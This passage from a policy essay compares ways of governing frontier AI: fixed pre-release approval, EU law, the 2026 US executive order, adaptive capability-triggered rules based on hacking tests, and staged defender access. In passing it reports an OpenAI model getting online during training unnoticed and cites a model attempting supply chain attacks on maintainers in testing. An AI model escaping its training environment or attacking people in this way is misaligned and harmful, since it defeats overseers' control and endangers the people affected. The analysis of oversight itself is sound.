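Amodei's main example is hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Something similar sometimes happens with customers and the press.

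This is Amodei's own account, and thezvi objects that applicants know what Anthropic likes to hear, so they may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. But employees do put pressure on AI companies. In the summer of 2026, some OpenAI researchers signed a petition for a slower pace, months before the company published its own proposal for limits.

Anthropic published the first safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. The race to the top doesn't fully explain this spread, because governments also helped. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write such policies. In 2026, Anthropic also agreed to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. According to thezvi, neither company has fully delivered that access, partly because both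 have trade secrets to protect.

The main objection is that leading the race also speeds it up, because competitors have to improve their models each time Anthropic releases a better one. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he says a leader can pull others towards good practice with more force. He also concedes that a company can set a good example without being in first place, and thezvi asks why Anthropic then needs to lead. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, objects more broadly that a company known for caution makes building AI look acceptable for everybody (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

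Anthropic could reply that a company in second place can fund less safety research and attracts fewer safety researchers. That may be true, but any company near the front could make the same argument. The record so far suggests that rivals copy practices that take little time, such as publishing a policy, much more readily than they copy a delay. When Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. OpenAI published an essay on the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay in 2026.

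## The case for caution through fixed rules and approval before release

When one company delays a release, its rivals rarely do the same, but a law can make them all wait. A cautious law would set the requirements in advance, keep them stable long enough for companies and courts to learn them, and have someone check the most dangerous products before release. Aircraft makers and drug companies already work under rules like these.

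### Why check before release

A company can withdraw a product but can't always undo the harm it caused. Moltbook's quick repair couldn't have recovered any stolen login tokens. Frontier models could cause much worse harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon.

A check before release is most valuable for models with downloadable weights. Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3.1 Pro because people have already downloaded the weights, whereas Anthropic can switch off a model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers.

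Developers also know more about their systems than the public does. They have seen the failed tests and heard their staff's objections, while outsiders see only a launch date and whatever the company chooses to publish. But regulators often know too little as well, so this gap supports making companies disclose their tests and admit outside testers at least as much as it supports giving an official the final say over releases.

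Finally, companies can prepare for a stable, published rule, and judges can enforce it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export-control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption strength. Companies could work out their obligations from these thresholds even though the government kept its own assessment methods secret. When a rule binds every competitor, obeying it also puts no company at a competitive disadvantage.

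### Precaution, weak and strong

The *precautionary principle* has a weak form and a strong one. Under the weak form, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong form, nobody may introduce a new product until its makers prove that it will cause no harm.

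The policy scholar Adam Thierer has championed the opposite default, *permissionless innovation*. Under this approach, people may release new products unless someone can show they are seriously harmful, and courts and regulators deal with most problems as they appear.

No developer of AI or any other large program could satisfy the strong form, because all large programs contain undiscovered flaws. The strong form is also little help when waiting is dangerous too, for example when a hospital needs a new model to find security flaws in its software.

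The weak form requires comparing the cost of a delay with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose users gain $50 million a day from a new model, so a 30-day delay for review costs them $1.5 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one by more than 0.15 percentage points. A supporter of permissionless innovation could do the same calculation, assume a smaller reduction, and reject the review. Nobody knows the true reduction, so a lot depends on whether the developer has to show that the risk is small or the government has to show that it is large.

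### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem of timing now called *Collingridge's dilemma*. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The *pacing problem* is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), cites an international standard for managing AI risk that took four to five years to write. Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because even a parliament able to pass a law overnight in 2020 would not have known what the law should say.

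Anthropic has faced both parts of the dilemma. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but couldn't tell exactly how. It feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, so it favoured laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and incidents. Because of Claude Mythos, he later concluded that the risks had arrived and that binding rules were due. By then, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, which gives those companies a strong reason to resist restrictions.

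Requiring approval before release reduces the need for lawmakers to predict what models will do in five years, because they can set up a body to test each model as it arrives. But that body still has to know what to test for. For example, Anthropic's text-only tests missed the misuse that appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a spreadsheet.

### Europe's two laws

The European Union has written many of its requirements into law, but neither of its main laws in this area makes most companies wait for government permission.

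The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from cameras to robot lawn mowers. Manufacturers have to assess the risks, avoid selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix flaws throughout a declared support period. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The reporting duty covers any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first report due within 24 hours.

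The AI Act has strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants or decide who gets credit. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.

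The postponement did not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The voluntary code of practice, with its 20 business days of testing, belongs to this part of the law. The July amendment also gave the EU's AI Office more power over some systems built on these models. Its powers include inspections and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for as long as a breach continues, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

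The postponement shows how hard it is to keep to fixed rules. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament preferred fixed dates for the sake of "predictability and legal certainty", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the final law has them. But the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Companies could expect the delay from May, when negotiators agreed on it, but those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to.

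The new dates also give some companies a reason to hurry. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company with a nearly finished hiring tool would therefore benefit from launching it in November 2027, before the rules apply to such tools.

### Testing models like aircraft

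In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards. Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework at the same time. It would apply to developers that meet both of these conditions:

- They make models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

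These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would examine the models and publish a review of the company's own risk report. A government agency could then act if it found any of four violations:

- The required documents or evaluation were missing.
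- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The models, even with their safeguards, posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic's own release of Claude Opus 4.6, which had no formal assessment from Apollo Research, could have broken the rule on time and access.

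Anthropic's framework is looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design, but the framework sets no length for a review before release and doesn't clearly require a company to wait for the result. Anthropic suggests that governments could begin with a lighter version, and under one of the framework's options the agency could act only by going to court. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI had published a weaker proposal eight days earlier, in which the evaluator couldn't block a release.

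### The American framework and two missing models

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary review of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the review covers, using a classified test of the models' hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners". A company may share a model with these partners well before it goes on sale, so the common description of this period as 30 days before public release can be misleading. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval.

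Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities, a term it doesn't clearly define. It leaves out downloadable models, which nobody can recall once they are released. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in mid-October that the public still couldn't tell which models the framework covered.

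Well before the framework was finished, the government showed it could act without one. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

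OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the order, as a limited preview at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared it for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that this is licensing in practice, because every developer has seen what can happen to a company that resists. OpenAI's compliance is consistent with that argument, although the company may also have thought the request sensible.

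The legal basis for compulsory approval is doubtful. Just Security, a legal commentary site, says it would need an existing statutory power or a new law. A Harvard Law Review essay questions whether export-control law fits what the Commerce Department did. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the outcome of the department's action the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release.

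The episode is therefore poor evidence against approval before release, since Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and the government had published no standard for the model to meet. It is better evidence for stable rules, such as those the Atlantic Council proposes: public criteria for restricting a model, a written finding of broad and ongoing harm, and notice to Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government had new evidence.

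Stricter bills are before Congress. The proposed Secure AI Act would make access for the NSA compulsory, with at least 21 calendar days' lead time, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The strictest bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and it would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

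| Measure and status in December 2026 | What triggers it | Who decides | How long it takes | If the company doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: law, most duties from December 2027 | Selling a digital product in the EU | Usually the manufacturer, by assessing itself | No set wait | It can't lawfully sell the product |
| AI Act, high-risk uses: law, duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Use in a listed area or regulated product | The company or an outside assessor | No set wait | Fines |
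| AI Act, general-purpose models: law, already applies | Offering the model in the EU | The EU's AI Office enforces the duties | No set wait | Fines |
| Anthropic's framework: proposal | Training size, plus revenue or spending | A government agency, possibly through a court | Not set | Fines or blocked releases |
| US framework: voluntary and unpublished | Hacking ability above a secret threshold | The director of the NSA | Up to 30 days before release to partners | No formal penalty |
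| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5: lifted | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | The Commerce Department | Reportedly 90 minutes' notice | Penalties under export law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: bill | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits | Congress, in the law itself | No approval available | The system would be illegal |

No measure now in force formally requires frontier model developers to wait for government approval before release. Claims that approval rules slow AI or make it safer are therefore mostly about a policy nobody has tried.

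### Rules grow old

Amodei illustrates this objection with Anthropic's own safety policy. When a company sets a list of requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Anthropic could rewrite its policy, but a legislature would find it much harder to rewrite a law.

The Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act on 15 September 2022, two and a half months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of its duties will not apply until more than five years after the proposal. Mayoral-Vilches searched the final text and found nothing about AI as a tool for attackers.

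A law can avoid some of this by setting the duty and leaving the details to an agency. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities but doesn't list the ones to look for. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. Lawmakers can also amend laws fairly quickly. The AI Act amendment took about nine months from proposal to publication. It added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. However, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly gained time and left the law's excessive demands in place.

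But companies can't rely on any detail that an agency can change. A law that an agency could rewrite every month would stay up to date but lose much of the advantage of a fixed rule.

### A certificate can become out of date

AI companies often change their products after launch, so an approval can apply to a version no longer in use. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to repeat their assessment after a "substantial modification". That covers large changes, but someone still has to decide whether new instructions for a chatbot are a substantial modification.

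The harder case, which Mayoral-Vilches raised in July 2026, is a product that hasn't changed but has become insecure because attack tools have improved. Even if a new hacking agent makes thousands of cameras easy to break into, it doesn't trigger a new assessment, because the cameras themselves haven't been modified. He proposes assessing products against an official, regularly updated estimate of what attackers can do, and reopening assessments when that estimate changes a lot.

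He also tested his recommended approach, continuous defence by AI agents. An attacking agent achieved 79% of its aims against an undefended humanoid robot and 14% against one with a defensive system. Against a robot lawn mower, its success fell from 75% to 8% when the defensive system was added. These were controlled tests of two products, and the researcher has a commercial interest in the result.

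His criticism of the certificate is fair, but it is too harsh on the law as a whole, because the Act also requires manufacturers to keep testing and repairing products after sale. A buyer should treat the certificate as evidence that the manufacturer did the required work at the time, and also check how long the support period lasts.

### Waiting has victims too

A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval. Amodei worries that the same system will hold back treatments that AI discovers, even though he wants stricter rules for AI itself. People who die waiting for a useful drug are harder to identify than the victims of a dangerous one, so regulators may give them too little weight.

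Delay can also harm security. When Fable 5 disappeared, defenders lost it along with everyone else. The security executive Katie Moussouris thought the information at issue was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. Requiring approval for every change would be worse, because attackers often exploit a newly published flaw within days, and a patch that waited 30 days for approval would often arrive too late.

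To avoid delaying repairs, lawmakers can require approval only for changes that add danger. Anthropic's framework would similarly require a developer to publish a safety report when a new model is materially more capable in one of the four dangerous areas or has materially weaker safeguards, so an ordinary patch would not require one. The Cyber Resilience Act's test of "substantial modification" can help in the same way, although it also lets certificates go out of date. It is difficult to check products more often and let repairs through more quickly with the same staff.

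### Who can afford the paperwork

A compliance cost of $10 million a year is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that hurt them less than their smaller competitors. They may also already do what the rules require. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest AI bills in US states had failed, while milder ones that resembled industry practice had become law.

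Lawmakers usually respond with exemptions. The EU's July amendment lets companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover use simplified technical documents for high-risk systems, an option that only smaller companies had before. Anthropic's framework exempts small developers entirely. This exemption is reasonable while dangerous models are very expensive to train, but Anthropic expects the computing power needed to train them may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on a model's capabilities may later make more sense.

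Secrecy is another burden on smaller companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the American framework, according to The Next Web. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know little about. Publishing the rules would cost the government almost nothing and would help these companies more than most exemptions.

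### Approval gives officials power

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any approval point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The Fable 5 case makes the warning more credible. The Pentagon had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic for months, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the order was about security.

Fixed rules partly guard against favouritism, because it is easier to prove when everyone can read the standard. One option in Anthropic's framework would let the agency act only on the four listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. Companies could also challenge a decision quickly in court. If American courts decide that AI models are protected speech, a licensing law would probably need safeguards like these anyway.

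The institute would prefer that companies voluntarily share new models with CAISI, the US government's testing body, a few weeks before release. This would need no new law and would give officials less power over companies, but companies could refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute reportedly got no access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

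## The case for rules that adapt as the technology changes

A fixed rule can be out of date before it takes effect, and a government with no rule may improvise one under pressure, as the US did with Fable 5. Supporters of *adaptive governance* hope to avoid both problems by having lawmakers plan a rule's revision when they write it. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) describes a system in which companies would have to meet minimum safety standards based on current knowledge, and governments would improve those standards as people learned more. The duties are binding from the first day, and the law says who will review them, on what evidence, and how a change takes effect.

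Adaptive governance differs from light regulation, which imposes few duties and can stay the same for decades, because adaptive rules can change and can also be very strict. It also differs from self-regulation, under which companies write their own rules and can drop them, as Anthropic did with its promise to stop regardless of what rivals did. Nor is it the same as delay, which only changes when a duty starts.

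### Why the rules might need to move

Reuel and Undheim think generative AI and its rules have to develop together, because knowledge about AI goes out of date within months, while lawmakers often leave a law unchanged for five or ten years. Most of the expertise is also inside AI companies, which own the computers that researchers need to gain it.

Advocates of adaptive rules mainly cite the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. General-purpose models have no single use, so negotiators had to add rules for them partway through the negotiations. If these models had become popular after the law passed, it might not have covered them.

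Reuel and Undheim also complain that the Act gives regulators no way to revise its threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations for the riskiest models. That seems to be wrong, since *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) explains that the Act largely leaves the definition of this category to the EU's AI Office. But the office can't change the fact that the Act regulates models instead of the companies that make them, which often makes it unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own duties.

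*Agile AI governance*, an article by Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga for the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting, proposes continuous monitoring instead of periodic audits. Software would keep attacking a running AI system to test it, raise an alert when the system behaved oddly, and tighten the system's safeguards when a measurement passed a set level. They argue that the most serious operational risks appear after launch, as systems change and interact with other systems. Continuous monitoring makes sense for a product that changes as often as OpenClaw did, because an annual audit would soon be out of date.

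However, they give no figures for their claim that organisations with systematic monitoring suffer fewer delays. Banifatemi works for Cognizant, whose monitoring product the article recommends. An alert helps only if someone acts on it quickly, which didn't happen when an OpenAI model got online during training in September.

Winter and Bullock would hold back most new duties for now. Their strategy, *radical optionality*, is to avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building up the government's ability to regulate well later. It rests on four assumptions:

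1. AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and this could happen within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
3. A technology with that much military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

If the fourth assumption is right, a government that starts hiring experts once the danger is obvious has started too late.

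The proposal is "radical" in how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money spent on a measure, because a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would be worth far more. They are much more careful about harming innovation, so they favour measures that place little burden on companies, such as confidential reports to the government, independent audits, protection for employees who report dangers, and better pay for government AI experts. They say an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

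Winter and Bullock published their essay on 20 April 2026 and warned that an unprepared government might regulate clumsily. Less than eight weeks later, the Commerce Department issued its hasty order against Fable 5. The order supports the case for preparing, but the case for waiting was already weaker than the essay suggests. Winter and Bullock note that releasing a model like Claude Mythos without warning would probably have been legal and could have done significant harm. That seems like a good reason to impose at least one binding duty straight away.

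### The instruments

A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised trial of a product that doesn't fit the existing rules. Suppose a company wants an AI system to decide which hospital patients are most urgent. It applies to the regulator, and they agree on limits: two hospitals, six months, a nurse who checks every decision, and a report of every error. At the end, the regulator approves the product, refuses it or changes the rules. Reuel and Undheim would also use sandboxes to try out new policies, so that regulators learn what burdens a rule creates before imposing it on everyone.

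There is little evidence on how well AI sandboxes work. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga cite them as proof that policy can keep up with technology, but report no results from them. Sandboxes also suit a hospital tool better than a frontier model with downloadable weights, because nobody can confine a model to a few test sites once people can download it.

The other instruments change a rule that already applies. A law can set dates for reviewing its duties or make a duty expire unless lawmakers renew it. It can also leave technical details to an agency or a standards body, or include a *capability trigger*, which imposes a stricter duty once a model shows a certain ability. Triggers turn the "if-then commitments" in companies' safety policies into law.

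These instruments differ most in what happens when nobody gets around to making a decision.

| Instrument | What prompts a change | If nobody decides anything |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The results of the trial | The old rule stays |
| Scheduled review | A date | The old rule stays |
| Expiry date | A date | The rule disappears |
| Standards set outside the law | An agency's decision | The old standard stays |
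| Capability trigger | A test result | The duty tightens, if someone runs the test |

Expiry dates suit emergency restrictions, which officials might otherwise leave in place for years. But expiry dates are risky for basic protections, which a busy legislature may fail to renew. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became US law in 2023.

Their example of a detail that belongs outside the law is the cost threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have lowered the threshold fairly quickly, while lawmakers would have needed a new bill. But agencies and standards bodies can be slow too, as Europe's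 late standards for high-risk AI showed.

### A rule that tightens after a hacking test

Suppose a law required developers to give each new frontier model to a public testing body six weeks before release. Real test results show how such a rule might work.

1. The testing body switches off the model's safeguards and lets it attack a simulated company network 12 times. This measures what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards.
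2. If the model takes over the network even once, the body notifies the developer and publishes the result.
3. Two days later, stricter duties apply. The developer must protect the model's weights against theft and may offer the model only to vetted defenders.
4. The developer can release the model more widely after showing that its safeguards stop such attacks. It can appeal at any time, but the duties apply in the meantime.

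The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suitable test in Zero Energy, the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per run for that model, so twelve runs would cost about $2,000, and most would finish within a day if run in parallel. The duty can change without any action by lawmakers.

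The words "even once" matter because a capable model can fail most of its attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious flaws in every major operating system, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier AISI test, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. A rule that required success in half the attempts would have missed it. The number of attempts also matters, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts, but only a 66% chance in three.

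A pass-or-fail test also gives little warning. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run. Counting partial progress gives more warning. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22, so a regulator tracking completed steps would have seen models approaching the threshold.

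### When the test becomes outdated

Tests of hacking ability quickly become too easy for new models. In May 2026, Anthropic described ExploitBench as recently released. Less than four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Some tests are still hard enough to measure further improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

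In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated 8 months. At the newer rate, the length would about double in the five months AISI needed to build Zero Energy, and grow almost sixfold between annual reviews.

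A test can also contain mistakes. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of Zero Energy that they should have had to break into first. The simulated company also had no security staff to respond to an attack. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans to test models from both outside and inside the network in the next version. If a law had named Zero Energy as the official test, lawmakers would have had to vote on correcting the router error.

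The law should therefore name the testing body and the ability to be tested, and let the body replace the test. The body could start building a harder test as soon as a model got halfway through the current one. Until the new test was ready, existing duties would stay in force, and a developer that wanted lighter ones would have to show that its model fell below the threshold. OpenAI already follows a similar principle. It strengthened its controls on an early version of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. The law should also allow the rule to loosen. If ordinary company networks become much harder to attack, success against an old simulation will no longer show that a model is dangerous.

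The American executive order of June 2026 has some of these features. It requires officials to keep its hacking test up to date, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) says that developers can ask whether a model they are still building would be covered, and that officials may share their assessments. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that because the test is classified, the government could widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

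Keeping the test's tasks secret is sensible, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. There is much less reason to hide the threshold or what happens when a model passes it. The 30-day limit on the review looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long a review takes. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

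### Giving defenders the model first

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to more people later. If the model is good at hacking, it makes sense to start with the people who repair important software. This is called *differential access*, and the limits get stricter as models get more dangerous. A developer can promote a weak model and give it to every defender who wants it. It can offer a stronger one only to users it has checked, with fewer restrictions for those who have good security and maintain software that many others depend on. It can limit the most dangerous models to a handful of defenders. Denying everyone access isn't necessarily safer, because attackers may steal the model or get a similar one elsewhere.

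Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to Claude Mythos before the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, along with more than 40 other organisations. In late May, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in Firefox 148. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

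In October, Anthropic split the programme into three levels of access, described in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The first is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and the second adds authorised attacks on a customer's systems. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids. Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

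Partners found flaws much faster than organisations fixed them. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (Punto Informatico, 2026) reports that organisations had released more than 9,300 patches by October, about one for every 14 flaws found. The share of flaws fixed is uncertain because the figures come from only 33 organisations and one patch can repair several flaws.

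Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a harsher analysis by VulnCheck's Garrity. In early November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed only 217 of its 37,966 findings as fixed, about 0.6%, though Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of the findings to anyone. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. The maintainer of curl checked 34 of the 45 reports he had received, and 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

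A 30-day head start for defenders looks short. By 22 May, 45 days after the launch of Glasswing, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A better rule might end the head start once defenders had fixed a certain share of the serious flaws. It would also need a deadline, because overworked volunteers could otherwise hold up a release indefinitely, and rivals would catch up anyway. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

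Early access is also commercially valuable, so the choice of partners has to be fair. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* reports that the American order lets the government help choose them. Publishing the selection criteria would make favouritism easier to spot.

### What can go wrong with rules that change

Frequent rule changes are hard on small companies, which may not have a lawyer to track them. Reuel and Undheim suggest regular review dates, published reasons for each change, and transition periods in which companies can follow either the old rule or the new one. But a year is a long transition for AI. It would be better to reserve fast changes for duties triggered by dangerous abilities, and to change everything else on a slow, predictable schedule. As long as dangerous models are expensive to train, few small companies will face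 the fast changes. Uncertainty about the rules may also help different companies in different industries. Reuel and Undheim cite research by Stern, which found that uncertainty typically favours the first company to market in drugs but later entrants in medical devices.

Winter and Bullock favor rules that require companies to reduce risks but let them choose how. Such rules stay useful as the technology changes, but they can be too vague to enforce, because a company can claim that almost any effort was enough. Regulators can leave the method open and still require something they can check, such as a test result or a written plan. Under Winter and Bullock's proposal, auditors would judge whether a company's plan was good enough and whether the company had followed it.

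Regulators who have to keep learning also depend on companies to teach them, and this can go badly wrong. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, American regulators took less than two weeks to issue an emergency directive telling airlines how pilots should handle the fault, but they didn't understand the problem well enough. The aircraft kept flying, and a second one crashed the following March. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled regulators about the flight-control software involved.

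Winter and Bullock recommend that governments employ their own experts and protect employees who speak up. California's protection for people who report catastrophic AI risks covers only staff whose job is to deal with those risks, so a programmer who found a danger by chance might not qualify. Funding also matters, and the UK gives AISI about ten times what its American counterpart gets. But even good staff can't test a model that a company keeps from them, as reportedly happened with Mythos 5.1, so regulators also need a legal right to test.

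The most serious worry is that rules meant to be adapted later never will be. Medicines regulators have long faced this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug on early signs of benefit if the maker agrees to run another trial. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on these terms. The follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023, partly because the maker fought the decision.

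AI companies would have reason to fight a new restriction on a model that was already earning billions. This is a weakness of radical optionality, which prepares a government to act but leaves the decision to act for later. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then rules, but only as one of several ways to make regulation flexible. Those rules deserve a bigger role, because lawmakers can agree on what triggers a restriction before anyone knows whose model it will affect. A company that objects then has to persuade the government to change the law, not just to wait.

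## Shared minimum standards and coordinated limits on speed

A delay costs a company much less when its rivals have to wait too. Suppose three companies sell similar AI models, and each could spend an extra month testing its next one. A company that waits alone loses $300 million of business to the other two. If all three wait, they don't lose customers to each other, and each loses only $40 million from starting sales later. If the extra testing saves each company $100 million in breaches and lawsuits, all three should welcome a rule that makes everyone wait, though none would wait alone.

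Waiting still has a drawback under the rule, since customers get the better model a month later. The rule also fails if a fourth company that isn't bound by it takes the $300 million.

Many people who build AI accept this reasoning. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated one, because those tools don't exist yet.

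### Floors, triggered pauses and speed limits

Common rules could work in several ways:

- A *common floor* is a set of safeguards that every developer must have, such as protection against theft of a model's weights. A developer that has them can go as fast as it likes.
- A *triggered pause* stops several developers when one model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Until then, it costs them only the testing.
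- A *speed limit* restricts how quickly models improve, even if no model has failed a test.

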